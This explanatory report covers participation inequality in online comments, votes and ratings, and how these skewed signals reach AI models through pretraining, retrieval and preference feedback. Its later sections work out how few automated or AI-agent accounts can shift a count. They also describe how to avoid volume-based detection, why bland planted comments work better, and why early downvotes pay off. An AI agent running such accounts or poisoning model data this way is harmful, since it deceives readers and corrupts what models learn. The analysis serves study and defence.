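# How skewed participation makes online signals of public opinion vulnerable to AI agents

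## What counts as an online signal of public opinion and how it reaches AI models

An online signal of public opinion is a count or summary of online activity that someone treats as evidence of what a wider public thinks. Examples include the number of posts for and against a new law and the score under a forum comment. Journalists quote these figures and politicians watch them. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also collect much of the text and many of the ratings behind these figures to train their systems.

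Online signals of public opinion are built from different kinds of activity. Posts and comments are texts that an analyst has to summarize, either by counting how many mention a subject or by using software to sort them into favorable and unfavorable. Votes and likes are single clicks, which take little effort and are easy to add up. People rate AI answers by marking a chatbot's answer as good or bad, or by picking the better of two. Developers use the combined ratings as evidence of what people want from a model, though few people would call them public opinion.

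Survey replies are the oldest kind of signal, and they differ from the rest because the researcher chooses the people before collecting the answers. Reveilhac, Steinmetz and Morselli (2022) compared surveys with social media data in a review of 187 papers. Survey researchers observe individuals drawn from a list that represents a target population, whereas social media researchers may observe users, hashtags, replies, likes or places, and the people behind them have selected themselves. Social media data show changes of mood within hours and include subjects that no questionnaire writer thought of, but on average they have predicted elections less accurately than established surveys. Surveys also have a problem with participation, since fewer than one person in ten now answers an election poll. The closest online equivalent to that response rate is the share of people online who discuss a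 given topic on a given day, which *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey* (2016) puts at a small fraction of a percent.

### Counting comments and counting people

Suppose ten people read a news article about a proposed bus lane. One dislikes the plan and writes nine comments against it. The other nine like the plan, but only one of them comments, and only once. Although every comment is honest and every account is genuine, opposition is 90 percent when measured by comments, 50 percent by commenters, and 10 percent by readers.

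The comment count is in effect a poll that weights each reader by the number of comments they write. Let reader *i* write *c*ᵢ comments, and let *x*ᵢ be 1 for a reader against the plan and 0 for a reader in favor. With *n* readers, the share opposed is Σ*c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ*c*ᵢ by comment count and Σ*x*ᵢ / *n* by headcount. The gap between the two equals the covariance of *c* and *x* (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) divided by the average number of comments per reader. In the bus-lane case, that is 0.8 divided by 1, the difference between 10 percent and 90 percent. Unequal participation therefore biases the signal only when readers who comment a lot hold different views from those who comment little or not at all. However, it always makes the result depend on very few people, whichever way they lean.

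In *The Tip of the Iceberg* (2025), Lisa Oswald and colleagues describe a small minority of users who write most political content online while the majority reads in silence. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, explains that this imbalance can lead both users and researchers who study the posts to misjudge the public. The researchers' findings then reach legislators and people who never use the platform.

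The choice of unit can change the picture of a whole electorate. Yang, Hui and Menczer (2020), in *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations*, collected about 60 million tweets by 3.5 million users around the 2018 midterm elections and drew two samples from them. For one they sampled tweets and took the authors, so that an account's chance of selection rose with its output. For the other they sampled accounts directly. Their yardstick was a group of 8,092 accounts that had posted an election-day photograph of a person who had evidently just voted. More than half of the accounts sampled by tweet posted over ten times a day, and as a group they were likelier than the voters to behave suspiciously and to share low-credibility information. The accounts sampled directly resembled the voters more closely. (People who post pictures of themselves with an "I Voted" sticker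 are hardly typical voters either, but they are at least people.)

An analyst who has the account names can correct part of the problem by making the author, rather than the text, the unit of analysis. Opinion researchers on the program of the World Association for Public Opinion Research did this with 53,806 tweets. In the bus-lane example, this step lowers opposition from 90 percent to 50 percent, but it cannot recover the views of the eight silent readers. It also assumes that each account belongs to a different person. If the opponent of the bus lane had written the nine comments from nine accounts, a count of commenters would still show nine against and one in favor.

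### Sybil accounts, coordinated networks and AI agents

Sybil accounts are many accounts that one party controls and presents as separate people. The name comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Computer scientists first used it for decentralized networks, which use redundancy to guard against faulty or hostile computers by checking with several instead of relying on one. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed that this protection fails when the several computers are really one, and that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. A count of online opinion has the same weakness, because its authority comes from the number of apparently independent voices. Douceur's epigraph quotes Judith Donath, who reported the claim that only "time and energy" limit how many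 personas a person can keep online, and in 2002 these were a serious limit.

Coordinated inauthentic behavior is a broader term for accounts that work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. One person may run a hundred accounts, or an office full of employees may run a few each. The term spread largely through Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which has changed its definition over time. Under Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, the term applies to sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators work to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that they "primarily seek to manipulate public debate." Meta has dropped that condition from the policy, but a separate Meta security page still describes the practice in those terms. Anyone comparing counts of such networks across years therefore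 has to check which definition was in force.

An AI agent is a language model set up to act by itself over many steps, for example to run an account and reply to others. A language model alone only produces text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer turns one into an agent by giving it a goal, connecting it to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and surrounding it with software that lets it plan, act, look at the result and act again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies this capacity to act, with direct effects on other systems, as what separates agents from earlier generative AI.

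Automated accounts are much older than language models. A scripted bot might post the same slogan from fifty accounts every twenty minutes, or pick its sentences from a list of templates. If another user asks it a question, it repeats the slogan or doesn't reply. An AI agent can start from a short description, such as a retired bus driver who thinks the new lane will ruin the high street, and write a different comment each time. It can also store the personal details the account has claimed, so that later comments don't contradict them, and answer other users' objections.

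These differences weaken the clues that older detectors used. According to *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), early methods looked for repetitive, template-like text with a small vocabulary, or for implausibly frequent posting, and conventional detectors now perform worse because bots adapt their wording and behavior. The paper's own system combines profile details, the rhythm of posts and replies, and estimates of whether a machine wrote the text. It correctly classified 98.46 and 97.50 percent of accounts on two public datasets. One dataset came from real Twitter accounts and the other from a simulation, so the figures describe success against those particular bots, and an operator who knows what a detector looks for can build new bots differently.

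None of these terms implies the others. An agent can run an openly labeled account without deceiving anyone, and a patient person can run a dozen Sybil accounts by hand. The worry is about combining them, because software then does the work that used to limit how many convincing people one person could pretend to be.

### Three ways into an AI model

A comment posted today can affect what an AI model writes later in more than one way. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of training information: the public internet, material from partners, and what users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Models learn from public text mainly during pretraining, and from human judgments through preference feedback. Only after training can the finished system also use retrieval to look things up.

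**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, much of it from the web. A program called a crawler follows links and saves the pages it finds. The developer then removes duplicates and some harmful material. The model works through the remaining text, predicting what comes next, and after each error the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives the size of its datasets as trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic (2026), in its public summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5, gives the collection period as March 2024 to July 2026 and says that its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data."

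If a crawler saves the comments under the bus-lane article, they enter the training data as ten pieces of text. Nine are hostile and one is friendly, so the hostile view has nine times as many chances to change the model's weights. Nobody polls the public at any point in this process. Removing duplicates works well against a slogan pasted nine times, but less well against nine differently worded complaints. It is hard to predict from the counts alone how much of the imbalance will remain in the finished model, because the ten comments are a tiny part of the training data and the developer later trains the model further.

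**Retrieval** means looking up web pages or documents when a question is asked and basing the answer on them. When a user asks what local people think of the bus lane, the system runs a search, fetches some of the results, and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model's weights do not change, so a page stops influencing answers once the system stops fetching it. But a page can influence answers the day it is posted, without waiting for the next round of training. An answer may draw on only a handful of pages, so each counts for far more than it would in pretraining. Votes and likes can affect answers indirectly, because on many sites they determine which comment appears at the top.

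**Preference feedback** consists of human ratings or choices between answers, which developers use to train or compare models. In training, raters usually see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developer then trains a second model to predict their choices by giving higher scores to answers that raters tend to prefer, and adjusts the main model toward answers that score well. Some ratings come from paid workers following instructions, and others come from ordinary users after release, for instance through a thumbs-up button. Of the three routes, this one most resembles a vote, and the bus lane arithmetic applies to it directly. If one person submits nine out of ten ratings, the scoring model learns mostly that person's taste, unless the developer limits how much each rater can contribute.

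Survey results usually reach a model through an article that reports them. Whether a crawler saves the article or a search returns it, the model receives the reported percentages but not the individual answers behind them.

### Three questions to keep apart

Claims about manipulated opinion and AI often slide from one proposition to a stronger one. The evidence has to answer three questions separately:

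1. Can somebody distort the signal?
2. Has anybody distorted it?
3. Did an AI model change as a result?

Experiments and calculations can establish whether distortion is possible. If researchers post from invented accounts and a ranking changes, the ranking can be manipulated. To establish that someone has done this outside a study, investigators have to find the accounts and show that someone coordinated them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, describes the real-world use of AI for manipulation as "documented but not yet widespread." That description covers only the cases people have found, and successful operations are harder to find than clumsy ones.

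Even a proven influence operation may have had no effect. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) notes that the large Twitter operation run by Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Effects on AI models are different from effects on human readers, but the same caution applies. Finding a network of fake sites, or even finding its pages in a crawler's saved data, does not show that any model answers differently because of them.

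Showing that a distorted signal changed a model requires a comparison. This is fairly easy for retrieval, because many systems cite the pages they use, and a researcher can ask the same question with and without a given page. For pretraining, the clean test is to train two models that differ only in the suspect text, which is affordable with small models and very expensive with leading ones. For preference feedback, the decisive records are the ratings and the accounts that submitted them, which the developer usually holds. Outsiders who want to trace a change in a commercial model to a distorted signal must therefore rely largely on developers' disclosures, and a phrase like "most forms of publicly available online data" is too vague to help them much.

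## How few users produce most of what is posted

Many real comment sections resemble the invented one about the bus lane, in which one reader wrote nine of the ten comments. Researchers use the term "participation inequality" for this pattern, in which a small share of users produces most of the posts, comments or edits. Will Hill of Bell Communications Research studied it in depth in the early 1990s. His colleague Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in website usability, later wrote in *The 90-9-1 Rule for Participation Inequality* (2006) that in most online communities 90 percent of users never contribute, 9 percent contribute a little and 1 percent account for almost all the activity.

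### Checking the 90-9-1 rule

The three numbers are a rule of thumb that people in digital marketing repeated for years without much evidence. Van Mierlo (2014) was one of the first to look for evidence, in *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*. He counted posts on four support sites, for problem drinking, depression, panic disorder and smoking. Their 63,990 registered members had written 578,349 posts. The most active 1 percent, 641 people, wrote 73.6 percent of the posts. The next 9 percent wrote 24.7 percent, and everyone else wrote 1.7 percent.

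He concluded that the rule held, which slightly overstates the fit. He had divided members into groups of 1, 9 and 90 percent in advance, so he could measure how much each group wrote but not whether the real boundaries lie there. In fact, 19.4 percent of members had posted at least once, about twice the 10 percent expected under the rule. The top group's share of posts also varied, from 59 percent on the problem-drinking site to 75 percent on the smoking site.

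Some communities depart much further from the rule. *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* describes a group for patients with a rare illness, in which 59.7 percent of the 774 members had posted or commented. Even there, the ten members who started the most discussions also wrote 35 percent of all the comments.

The figures depend heavily on whom the researcher counts as a user. For *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* (2021), Pew Research Center surveyed 2,548 Twitter users from a panel it recruits by random sampling of home addresses, so people who never tweet could be selected too. It then followed the 917 who had shared the name of a public account. Over three months in 2021, the most active quarter wrote 97 percent of the tweets, while the typical member of the other three quarters wrote none. In Pew's 2024 study of American adults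 on TikTok, the most active quarter had made 98 percent of the public videos, and about half of these users had never posted one.

The skew looks milder when researchers leave silent users out. *Temporal Dynamics of User Engagement in Professional Video Communities* (2026) covers comments under legal videos on the Chinese site Bilibili and counts only people who commented. The most active 8 percent of these commenters wrote about 40 percent of the comments.

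### Measures of inequality

The Gini index, which economists developed for incomes, makes such cases easier to compare by reducing each to a single number from 0 (everyone contributes equally) to 1 (one user contributes everything). It is the average difference in comment counts across all pairs of users, including each user paired with themselves, divided by twice the mean count. For the ten bus-lane readers, the index is 0.88. For only the two who commented, with nine comments and one, it is 0.40. Both figures describe the same behavior, so a Gini index is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes users who never commented.

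The Palma index is the share of content written by the most active 10 percent of users divided by the share written by the least active 40 percent. A value of 5 means that the first group wrote five times as much as the second. Analysts often report it with the Gini index because very different distributions can have the same Gini value, and because the Gini index responds mostly to changes in the middle of the distribution.

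Both indexes summarize a distribution without describing its shape. Researchers usually describe the shape with a power law, in which very large values are rare but common enough to account for much of the total. In its simplest form, the Pareto distribution, every user writes at least *m* comments, and the fraction who write more than *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*a*. Doubling *x* therefore always divides the number of users above it by 2^*a*. In an exponential distribution, that number falls much faster, because adding a fixed amount to *x* divides it by a constant factor. If the average is ten comments, practically no one writes a thousand under an exponential distribution, while under a power law such users can write a good part of the total.

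The exponent *a* fixes how much the top users write. If *a* is greater than 1, the top fraction *f* of users produces

*f*^(1 − 1/*a*)

of the total. The derivation is short. The cut-off *t* that separates the top fraction satisfies *f* = (*m*/*t*)^*a*, so *t* = *m* × *f*^(−1/*a*). In a Pareto distribution, the average among users above any cut-off is *a*/(*a* − 1) times that cut-off, and the average among all users is *a*/(*a* − 1) times *m*. The top group's share of the total is its share of users multiplied by the ratio of the two averages, *f* × *t*/*m*, which gives the formula. An exponent of about 1.16 reproduces the familiar rule that 20 percent of people account for 80 percent of the results. As *a* rises, the top share shrinks toward *f* itself, which would be perfect equality.

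In the largest test case, Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, collected 260 million comments by 6.2 million users of Naver News, South Korea's largest news site, where readers use one account to comment on articles from many outlets. The comments date from January 2008 to September 2020 and were posted on each day's 30 most-read articles in each of six sections. About 87 percent of Koreans get online news from the site, so lack of access explains little of why people don't comment. On average, the most active 10 percent of commenters wrote 50.11 percent of the comments, and the least active half wrote 14.99 percent.

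Putting *f* = 0.1 and a share of 0.5011 into the formula gives *a* ≈ 1.43. With that exponent, the bottom half should write 1 − 0.5^0.3, or 18.8 percent. The real bottom half wrote about a fifth less than that, so the fit is only approximate. It seems better at the other end. By Kim and Noh's calculation, the top 1 percent in each section exceeded the section's average output by 23 to 30 times that average. This means that they wrote 24 to 31 percent of the comments there, and the formula gives 25 percent. (The match may be partly luck, since the two calculations group the comments differently.)

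The exponent alone can be misleading, as the Bilibili comments show. Their fitted exponent corresponds to *a* = 1.29, for which the formula predicts that the top 8 percent of commenters wrote 57 percent of the comments. They actually wrote 40 percent. The formula assumes a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit, but fewer than one Bilibili commenter in five thousand wrote more than a hundred comments.

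Participation is also more skewed over longer periods, such as the many years a crawler's archive can span, because occasional commenters come and go while regulars keep adding to their totals. Over the whole Naver archive, users average 42 comments each, yet Kim and Noh note that most post only one or two. If the less active half wrote at most two comments each, they contributed no more than about 2.4 percent of the archive. The 14.99 percent must therefore be an average over shorter periods.

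### Where the skew grows and how well it lasts

On Naver, participation was most unequal in political news by both indexes, followed by society and economy. It was more even in life and culture and in technology. In every section, inequality was also higher on more popular articles. Someone who gauges public opinion from the comments on the day's biggest political story is therefore relying on the comments most dominated by a few users.

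Kim and Noh also tracked the indexes in the weeks before South Korea's 2012 presidential election, the impeachment of President Park Geun-hye, and the 2017 presidential election. Inequality rose as each event approached, except that the Gini index was already high after the impeachment and did not rise further in 2017. Three events in one country are too few to establish a general rule, but the rise makes sense if committed partisans increase their commenting more than everyone else does.

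Their explanation of the gap is less convincing. They argue that heavy users' overproduction drives the inequality, because light users' output is fairly close to the section's average while that of the top 1 percent is far above it. But output can't fall below zero and has no upper limit, so any strongly skewed distribution would show the same pattern.

*Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the skew is specific to one site by comparing eight datasets from X, YouTube and Gab, a network with much looser moderation. The smallest dataset covers about 16,000 football videos, and the largest covers tens of millions of posts about the war in Ukraine. The study divided each dataset into five-day windows and recorded each user's number of posts and median likes and replies per post, using the median so that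 one viral post would not dominate. It then fitted a power law and an exponential to each window and measured which was closer to the data. The power law was closer in almost every case, and the degree of concentration stayed much the same over time.

The result shows that the distributions have heavy tails, but not that they are power laws, because a power law can easily fit data like these better than an exponential does. A stricter test would compare the power law with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, and which also produces a few enormous values. Pecile and colleagues did not include this comparison. The two distributions can be difficult to tell apart on a finite dataset, but the choice between them matters in practice because they imply different estimates of how extreme the most extreme users will be.

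They also found that the likes and replies users received had heavy tails much more consistently than the number of posts users wrote. In several windows, posting was fairly even, perhaps because five days are too few for prolific users to pull far ahead. A signal based on engagement therefore probably depends on even fewer authors than one based on posts. However, the data include only the total number of likes on each post, not how many different people gave them.

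Pecile and colleagues interpret the stability as a structural result of limited attention that design changes can do little to alter. But they also report that datasets from the same platform resemble one another whatever the topic, and suggest that recommendation systems and other platform features may be the reason. If so, design matters a good deal, but observing three platforms without changing their design cannot settle the question.

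Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, recruited 520 Americans through Reddit advertisements and randomly assigned them to six private communities. For four weeks in the summer of 2024, the researchers posted statements on 20 political issues for members to discuss. Of the 520 members, 331 commented. They wrote 5,819 comments, about 17 each on average, and the most active member wrote 114.

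In two of the communities, members could earn two dollars for every day on which they wrote at least one serious comment, up to 40 dollars. In two others, the researchers reminded members to stay civil and switched on Reddit's automatic filters. The last two communities had neither. Payment reduced the Gini index significantly, though Oswald and colleagues call the effect limited for such a strong incentive. The reminders had no detectable effect on participation. Discussions were polite in all six communities, which left little for the reminders to improve. With only two communities per condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. The researchers mention limiting comments per user as another option, but they did not test it.

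Almost two-thirds of the members of these communities wrote at least one comment, a far higher share than on an ordinary site, because they had all signed up for a study of political discussion. Even so, a minority wrote most of the comments, and payment reduced this imbalance but did not eliminate it.

### Who writes the most

Oswald and colleagues surveyed everyone before and during the discussions, so they could describe the silent members as well as the talkative ones. Age, gender and education did not predict who stayed silent, but silent members were more likely to find the group toxic, polarized and disrespectful. Among those who wrote, men wrote more than women and nonbinary members, and people with a strong interest in politics wrote more than others.

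The members who wrote the most also tended to see the group as toxic and polarized, and to feel that their own opinions were further from the group's. Oswald and colleagues explain this as selection in two steps. Unpleasantness keeps sensitive people from writing, and those who remain either mind it less or find it stimulating. Posting often could also be part of the cause of these impressions, since members reported them while the discussions were going on, and someone who argues every day will attract more hostile replies.

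Pew Research Center found a similar tolerance on Twitter. About 24 percent of high-volume users had experienced harassment on the site, compared with 11 percent of other users, yet the high-volume users were less likely to call the tone of discussion a major problem.

On Naver, heavy commenters are more hostile than less active ones. Kim and Noh trained a language model to classify comments as civil, uncivil (insults and profanity) or hateful (attacks on groups such as women, migrants or a religion), and ran it on a 1 percent sample from each level of activity.

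| Commenters | Civil | Uncivil | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active 40 percent | 61.0% | 33.2% | 5.8% |
| Top 10 percent, without the top 1 percent | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Top 1 percent | 40.0% | 44.8% | 15.2% |

A comment from the most active 1 percent was about 2.6 times as likely to be hateful as one from the least active group. The gap was widest in political news. Four other language models gave the same ordering, although automatic classifiers miss coded insults, which Korean writers can disguise in many ways. Because the most active commenters also write a large share of the comments, readers see far more hostility than a survey of commenters would find.

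Heavy posters can also dominate one kind of content without dominating the rest of a platform. Iyer cites research published in *Science* in 2024 on "supersharers", a tiny minority of Twitter users who spread a disproportionate share of the fake news on the platform before the 2020 American election. Those stories would have looked far more popular in a count of shares than in a count of the people sharing them.

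A commenter who is hostile or drawn to false stories can still hold ordinary opinions. To know whether the most active users lean one way, researchers have to compare them with everyone else on a particular subject, and the answer changes with the subject. In Pew Research Center's survey, 44 percent of high-volume tweeters were under 30, compared with 20 percent of low-volume tweeters. But Americans aged 50 and over, who made up 24 percent of the country's adult Twitter users, wrote 78 percent of the political tweets, according to another Pew study reported in The Media Leader's *Pew: one-third of tweets from US adults are political*.

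American Twitter users lean Democratic and include as many women as men, but a statistical model described in Dartmouth's *Defining Participation Bias in Social Media* (2023) estimated that Republicans and men were overrepresented in the gun-control debate relative to their share of users. An analyst who corrected only for the make-up of Twitter as a whole would have adjusted in the wrong direction. The model estimates who is taking part by comparing posts with representative surveys on the same subject, so it cannot replace surveys altogether.

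### What readers conclude from the visible posts

The production-consumption gap is the difference between the few who post and the many who only read. According to *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a review by Oswald, Schulz, Hertwig, Lazer and Stier, this gap can hide both which way the majority leans and how widely opinions vary. If moderates seldom post, the visible debate seems split into two hostile camps even when most readers hold views in between.

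Iyer reports that the review describes two psychological steps. First, users overestimate how much moral outrage the people posting feel, and so imagine more hostility between groups than exists. Then, if they see a position repeatedly, they may assume most people hold it and begin to adopt it themselves. An inaccurate picture of opinion could eventually become accurate this way. The review suggests showing how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it, to make the passive audience visible.

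There is better evidence that readers misjudge the tone of online discussion than that they misjudge majority opinion. Oswald and colleagues cite studies in which users thought toxic behavior was more common than it was, and others in which the most active posters held more extreme opinions than the general population. It is reasonable to infer that readers also misjudge where the majority stands on an issue, but testing this directly would require asking them what they think most people believe and comparing their answers with a representative survey. In the Reddit experiment, the political opinions of silent members changed in much the same way as those of active members. This is a weak test of the second step, however, because the experiment lasted only four weeks and the participants were mostly liberal, like-minded strangers.

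Journalists and researchers can make the same mistake. Global Voices' *The illusion of online public opinion in Lebanon's political conflicts* (2026) describes how they turn to X during fast-moving events and treat trending topics as shorthand for public feeling. In the Lebanese data, media accounts made up 10.4 percent of users but 29.6 percent of the top 1 percent by engagement, so some of what journalists took for the public's reaction was a reaction to other journalists. Accounts outside the media earned less engagement per post, but they posted so much more that they still collected 74.8 percent of the total. Similarly, power users dominated discussion on the Canadian subreddit r/Canada before the 2025 federal election, according to Samara Centre's *2025 Federal Election Report 1* (2025).

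Unequal participation biases a count only if heavy and light posters hold different views, so one can object that none of this proves the result is distorted. Pew Research Center offers some support for this objection, having found that high- and low-volume tweeters looked "relatively similar" in basic demographics and attitudes, apart from age.

That finding matters, but it rests on a coarse comparison. The high-volume group included everyone who averaged at least 20 tweets a month, about a third of the sample, and on Naver the top 1 percent behaved differently even from the next 9 percent. Groups that are similar overall can also differ on particular subjects, as they did on gun control. An analyst therefore has to check each subject separately, which is often impossible because silent users leave nothing to compare.

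Even an unbiased count becomes less reliable as participation grows more unequal. Survey statisticians measure the loss with an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise answer. For *n* people whose comment counts are unrelated to their opinions, it is roughly *n* / (1 + (*s*/*µ*)²), where *µ* is the average number of comments and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the counts spread. In the Reddit experiment, *µ* was 17 and *s* was 19, so the 331 people who commented had an effective sample size of about 150. That was a mild case, in small communities over four weeks. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent below 2, such as the 1.43 for Naver, the standard deviation has no finite value, and the effective sample size depends almost entirely on how much the few heaviest users write. A newcomer who writes as much as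 they do outweighs hundreds of occasional commenters, and the count doesn't show whether that newcomer is an enthusiastic person or a piece of software.

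## How many automated accounts it takes to shift a signal

How many such newcomers it takes to change a count is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a discussion contains *V* genuine comments, that a share *p* of them favors one side, and that someone adds *A* comments that all favor that side. Favorable comments then number *pV* + *A* out of a total of *V* + *A*. Setting their share equal to a target *q* and solving for *A* gives

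*A* = *V*(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *q*).

Members of the Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues wrote 5,819 comments in four weeks, which gives a realistic scale for an estimate. The comments covered 20 separate issues, but if they had all been about one issue and split evenly between two sides, raising one side's share to 60 percent would take about 1,455 more comments (5,819 × 0.1 / 0.4). Fifteen automated accounts could write these over the same four weeks at just under 100 each, or three or four a day.

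| Target share, from an even split | Comments to add | Accounts writing 100 each | Planted share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 119 | 2 | 2% |
| 55% | 647 | 7 | 10% |
| 60% | 1,455 | 15 | 20% |
| 75% | 5,819 | 59 | 50% |
| 90% | 23,276 | 233 | 80% |

Breaking a tie takes far fewer comments than faking near-unanimity, because the opposing comments stay in the count and planted ones can only dilute them. Bringing a minority up to 50 percent takes as many planted comments as the gap between the two sides, so a side with 40 percent of the Reddit comments would need 1,164 more, which 12 accounts could post.

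The number of accounts needed also grows in proportion to the size of the discussion. If an article has 40 evenly divided comments, ten more on one side bring that side to 60 percent, and one person can write those in an evening without software. Automation matters more in large discussions, or when somebody wants to tilt hundreds of small ones at once.

### Why heavy posting gives so little away

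The most active human member in the experiment wrote 114 comments, more than the 97 per fake account, so a moderator who banned everyone above 90 would have removed that person along with the fifteen fake accounts. If comment counts had followed a bell curve with the same average (17) and spread, only about one person in 75,000 would have written as many as 97.

Automated accounts are harder to tell apart from heavy human commenters on a large site. Naver's commenters roughly follow a power law with an exponent of 1.43, which implies that about one in 150 writes more than ten times the average number of comments, or some 670 people among 100,000. If fifteen automated accounts also post at that rate and a filter flags everyone above ten times the average, about 98 percent of the flagged accounts belong to humans. Automated accounts are easier to spot in a small community, where fifteen newcomers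 who arrive together and write 97 comments each would stand out as a group.

An operator can also spread the comments across many accounts. If each account posts 17 comments, the human average, the operator needs 86 accounts, and no test based on comment volume can distinguish them from ordinary members. AI agents make this much easier, although the operator still has to register the accounts and hide the links between them.

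### When real users answer back

The formula holds only if every planted comment survives moderation, the analyst gives it the same weight as a genuine one, and real users carry on as if nothing had happened. The assumption about real users is the least safe, because provocative comments attract replies. Suppose each planted comment provokes, on average, *k* comments from people who disagree. The total then grows by *A*(1 + *k*), and the number required becomes

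*A* = *V*(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *q*(1 + *k*)).

If one planted comment in four draws a hostile reply, reaching 60 percent in the Reddit example takes 2,328 comments instead of 1,455. If one in two does, it takes 5,819. At two replies for every three planted comments, no number is enough, because the planted comments make up only 60 percent of those added and the overall share can approach 60 percent but never reach it. An operator who only wants to move the count therefore has a reason to write bland comments that provoke few replies.

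### Fewer voices than the volume suggests

Effective sample size shows how fragile a skewed count is even before anyone attacks it. Let person *i* have weight *w*ᵢ, here the number of comments they wrote. If people's opinions are independent and vary by the same amount σ², the variance of the weighted average is σ²Σ*w*ᵢ² / (Σ*w*ᵢ)². A plain average of *n* people has variance σ²/*n*. The effective sample size is the *n* that makes the two equal:

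*n* = (Σ*w*ᵢ)² / Σ*w*ᵢ²,

the sum of the weights, squared, divided by the sum of the squared weights.

For the two bus-lane commenters, who wrote nine comments and one, this gives 100/82, an effective sample size of about 1.2. In each section of Naver, the most active 1 percent of commenters wrote at least 24 percent of the comments. That alone limits the effective sample size to about 16 percent of the number of commenters, or about 160 for every thousand, however evenly everyone else writes.

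If an analyst counts each account as a separate person, adding the fifteen automated accounts to the Reddit commenters hardly changes the effective sample size of about 150. But all fifteen accounts express one operator's choice, and counting them as one person with a weight of 1,455 cuts the effective sample size to about 23. Even a large effective sample does not guarantee an accurate result, because the formula measures random error, not bias.

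### Early votes and apparent majorities

A planted vote can change the total by more than one vote, because people see earlier votes before they cast their own. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on a social news site by giving randomly chosen new comments one upvote or downvote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, and according to UPI (2013) users rated them 308,515 times, about three times each. An artificial upvote made positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised final scores by 25 percent.

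Artificial downvotes had no overall effect. Taylor (2013) explains in his own summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that some users corrected the negative vote while others joined in, and the two reactions cancelled out. The team also found little sign that the planted votes had merely attracted a different set of voters, and concluded that at least part of the planted votes' effect came from people changing their ratings.

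The pattern differs on Reddit. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) cast random votes on 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. Four days later, they compared the scores after subtracting their own votes. An upvote raised a post's final score by 11 percent on average and its chance of reaching 2,000 points by about 25 percent, but it did not reliably raise the average score of comments. A downvote lowered the scores of posts by 5 percent and of comments by 37 percent.

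The difference may come from how the sites order comments. The site in the 2013 experiment sorted by time, whereas Reddit sorts by score, so a downvote on Reddit also moves a comment down the page. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) uses a statistical model to separate the effect of earlier votes from the effect of rank in question-and-answer communities. It estimates that an answer is more likely to get a positive vote when its earlier votes are mostly positive, and less likely the lower it ranks. On a site that sorts by score, an operator may therefore gain more by voting down opponents' comments early than by replying to them.

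Votes also affect how much people write afterward. In an experiment with 22,856 users of Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (*Good Question!*, 2026) gave random anonymous upvotes to new questions. The upvote made a question more visible and more likely to get an answer. Within four weeks, users who received one or two upvotes were 6.3 percent more likely than others to ask another question and 12.9 percent more likely to answer someone else's. A second upvote had no additional effect, which suggests that the effect of adding votes levels off quickly.

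Herding adds real users' support to the operator's, just as hostile replies add opposition. If each planted vote attracts *h* further votes for the same side from real users, the operator needs only 1/(1 + *h*) as many planted votes. The experiments do not give a general value for *h* because the effect varied with the site, the kind of content and the direction of the vote.

An apparent majority might also discourage the other side from writing. According to the spiral of silence theory, which Noelle-Neumann introduced in 1974, people keep minority opinions to themselves because they fear isolation (*Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, 2025). If the theory holds, fifteen accounts add their own comments and also reduce the number of genuine opposing ones. But in the Reddit experiment, among people who had already started writing, those who felt further from the group's opinion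 wrote more.

Laboratory evidence for conformity is stronger, but laboratory conditions are very different from those in a comment section. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which one unsuspecting participant sits among confederates who all give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. Participants went along with the wrong answer 33 percent of the time, or 25 percent when correct answers earned money. For political statements, the rate was 38 percent. Participants had to answer aloud in front of strangers, and they may have agreed without changing their minds.

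Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, studied a setting closer to the online case by putting each of 127 people into a group chat with three AI agents. Opinions on factual claims moved fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant throughout. Shifts on questions of value were smaller and less consistent, and a lone dissenting agent slowed the change. Some participants found the agents repetitive or scripted, suspected coordinated pressure, and held to their original view more firmly. Fifteen similar-sounding accounts could provoke the same reaction.

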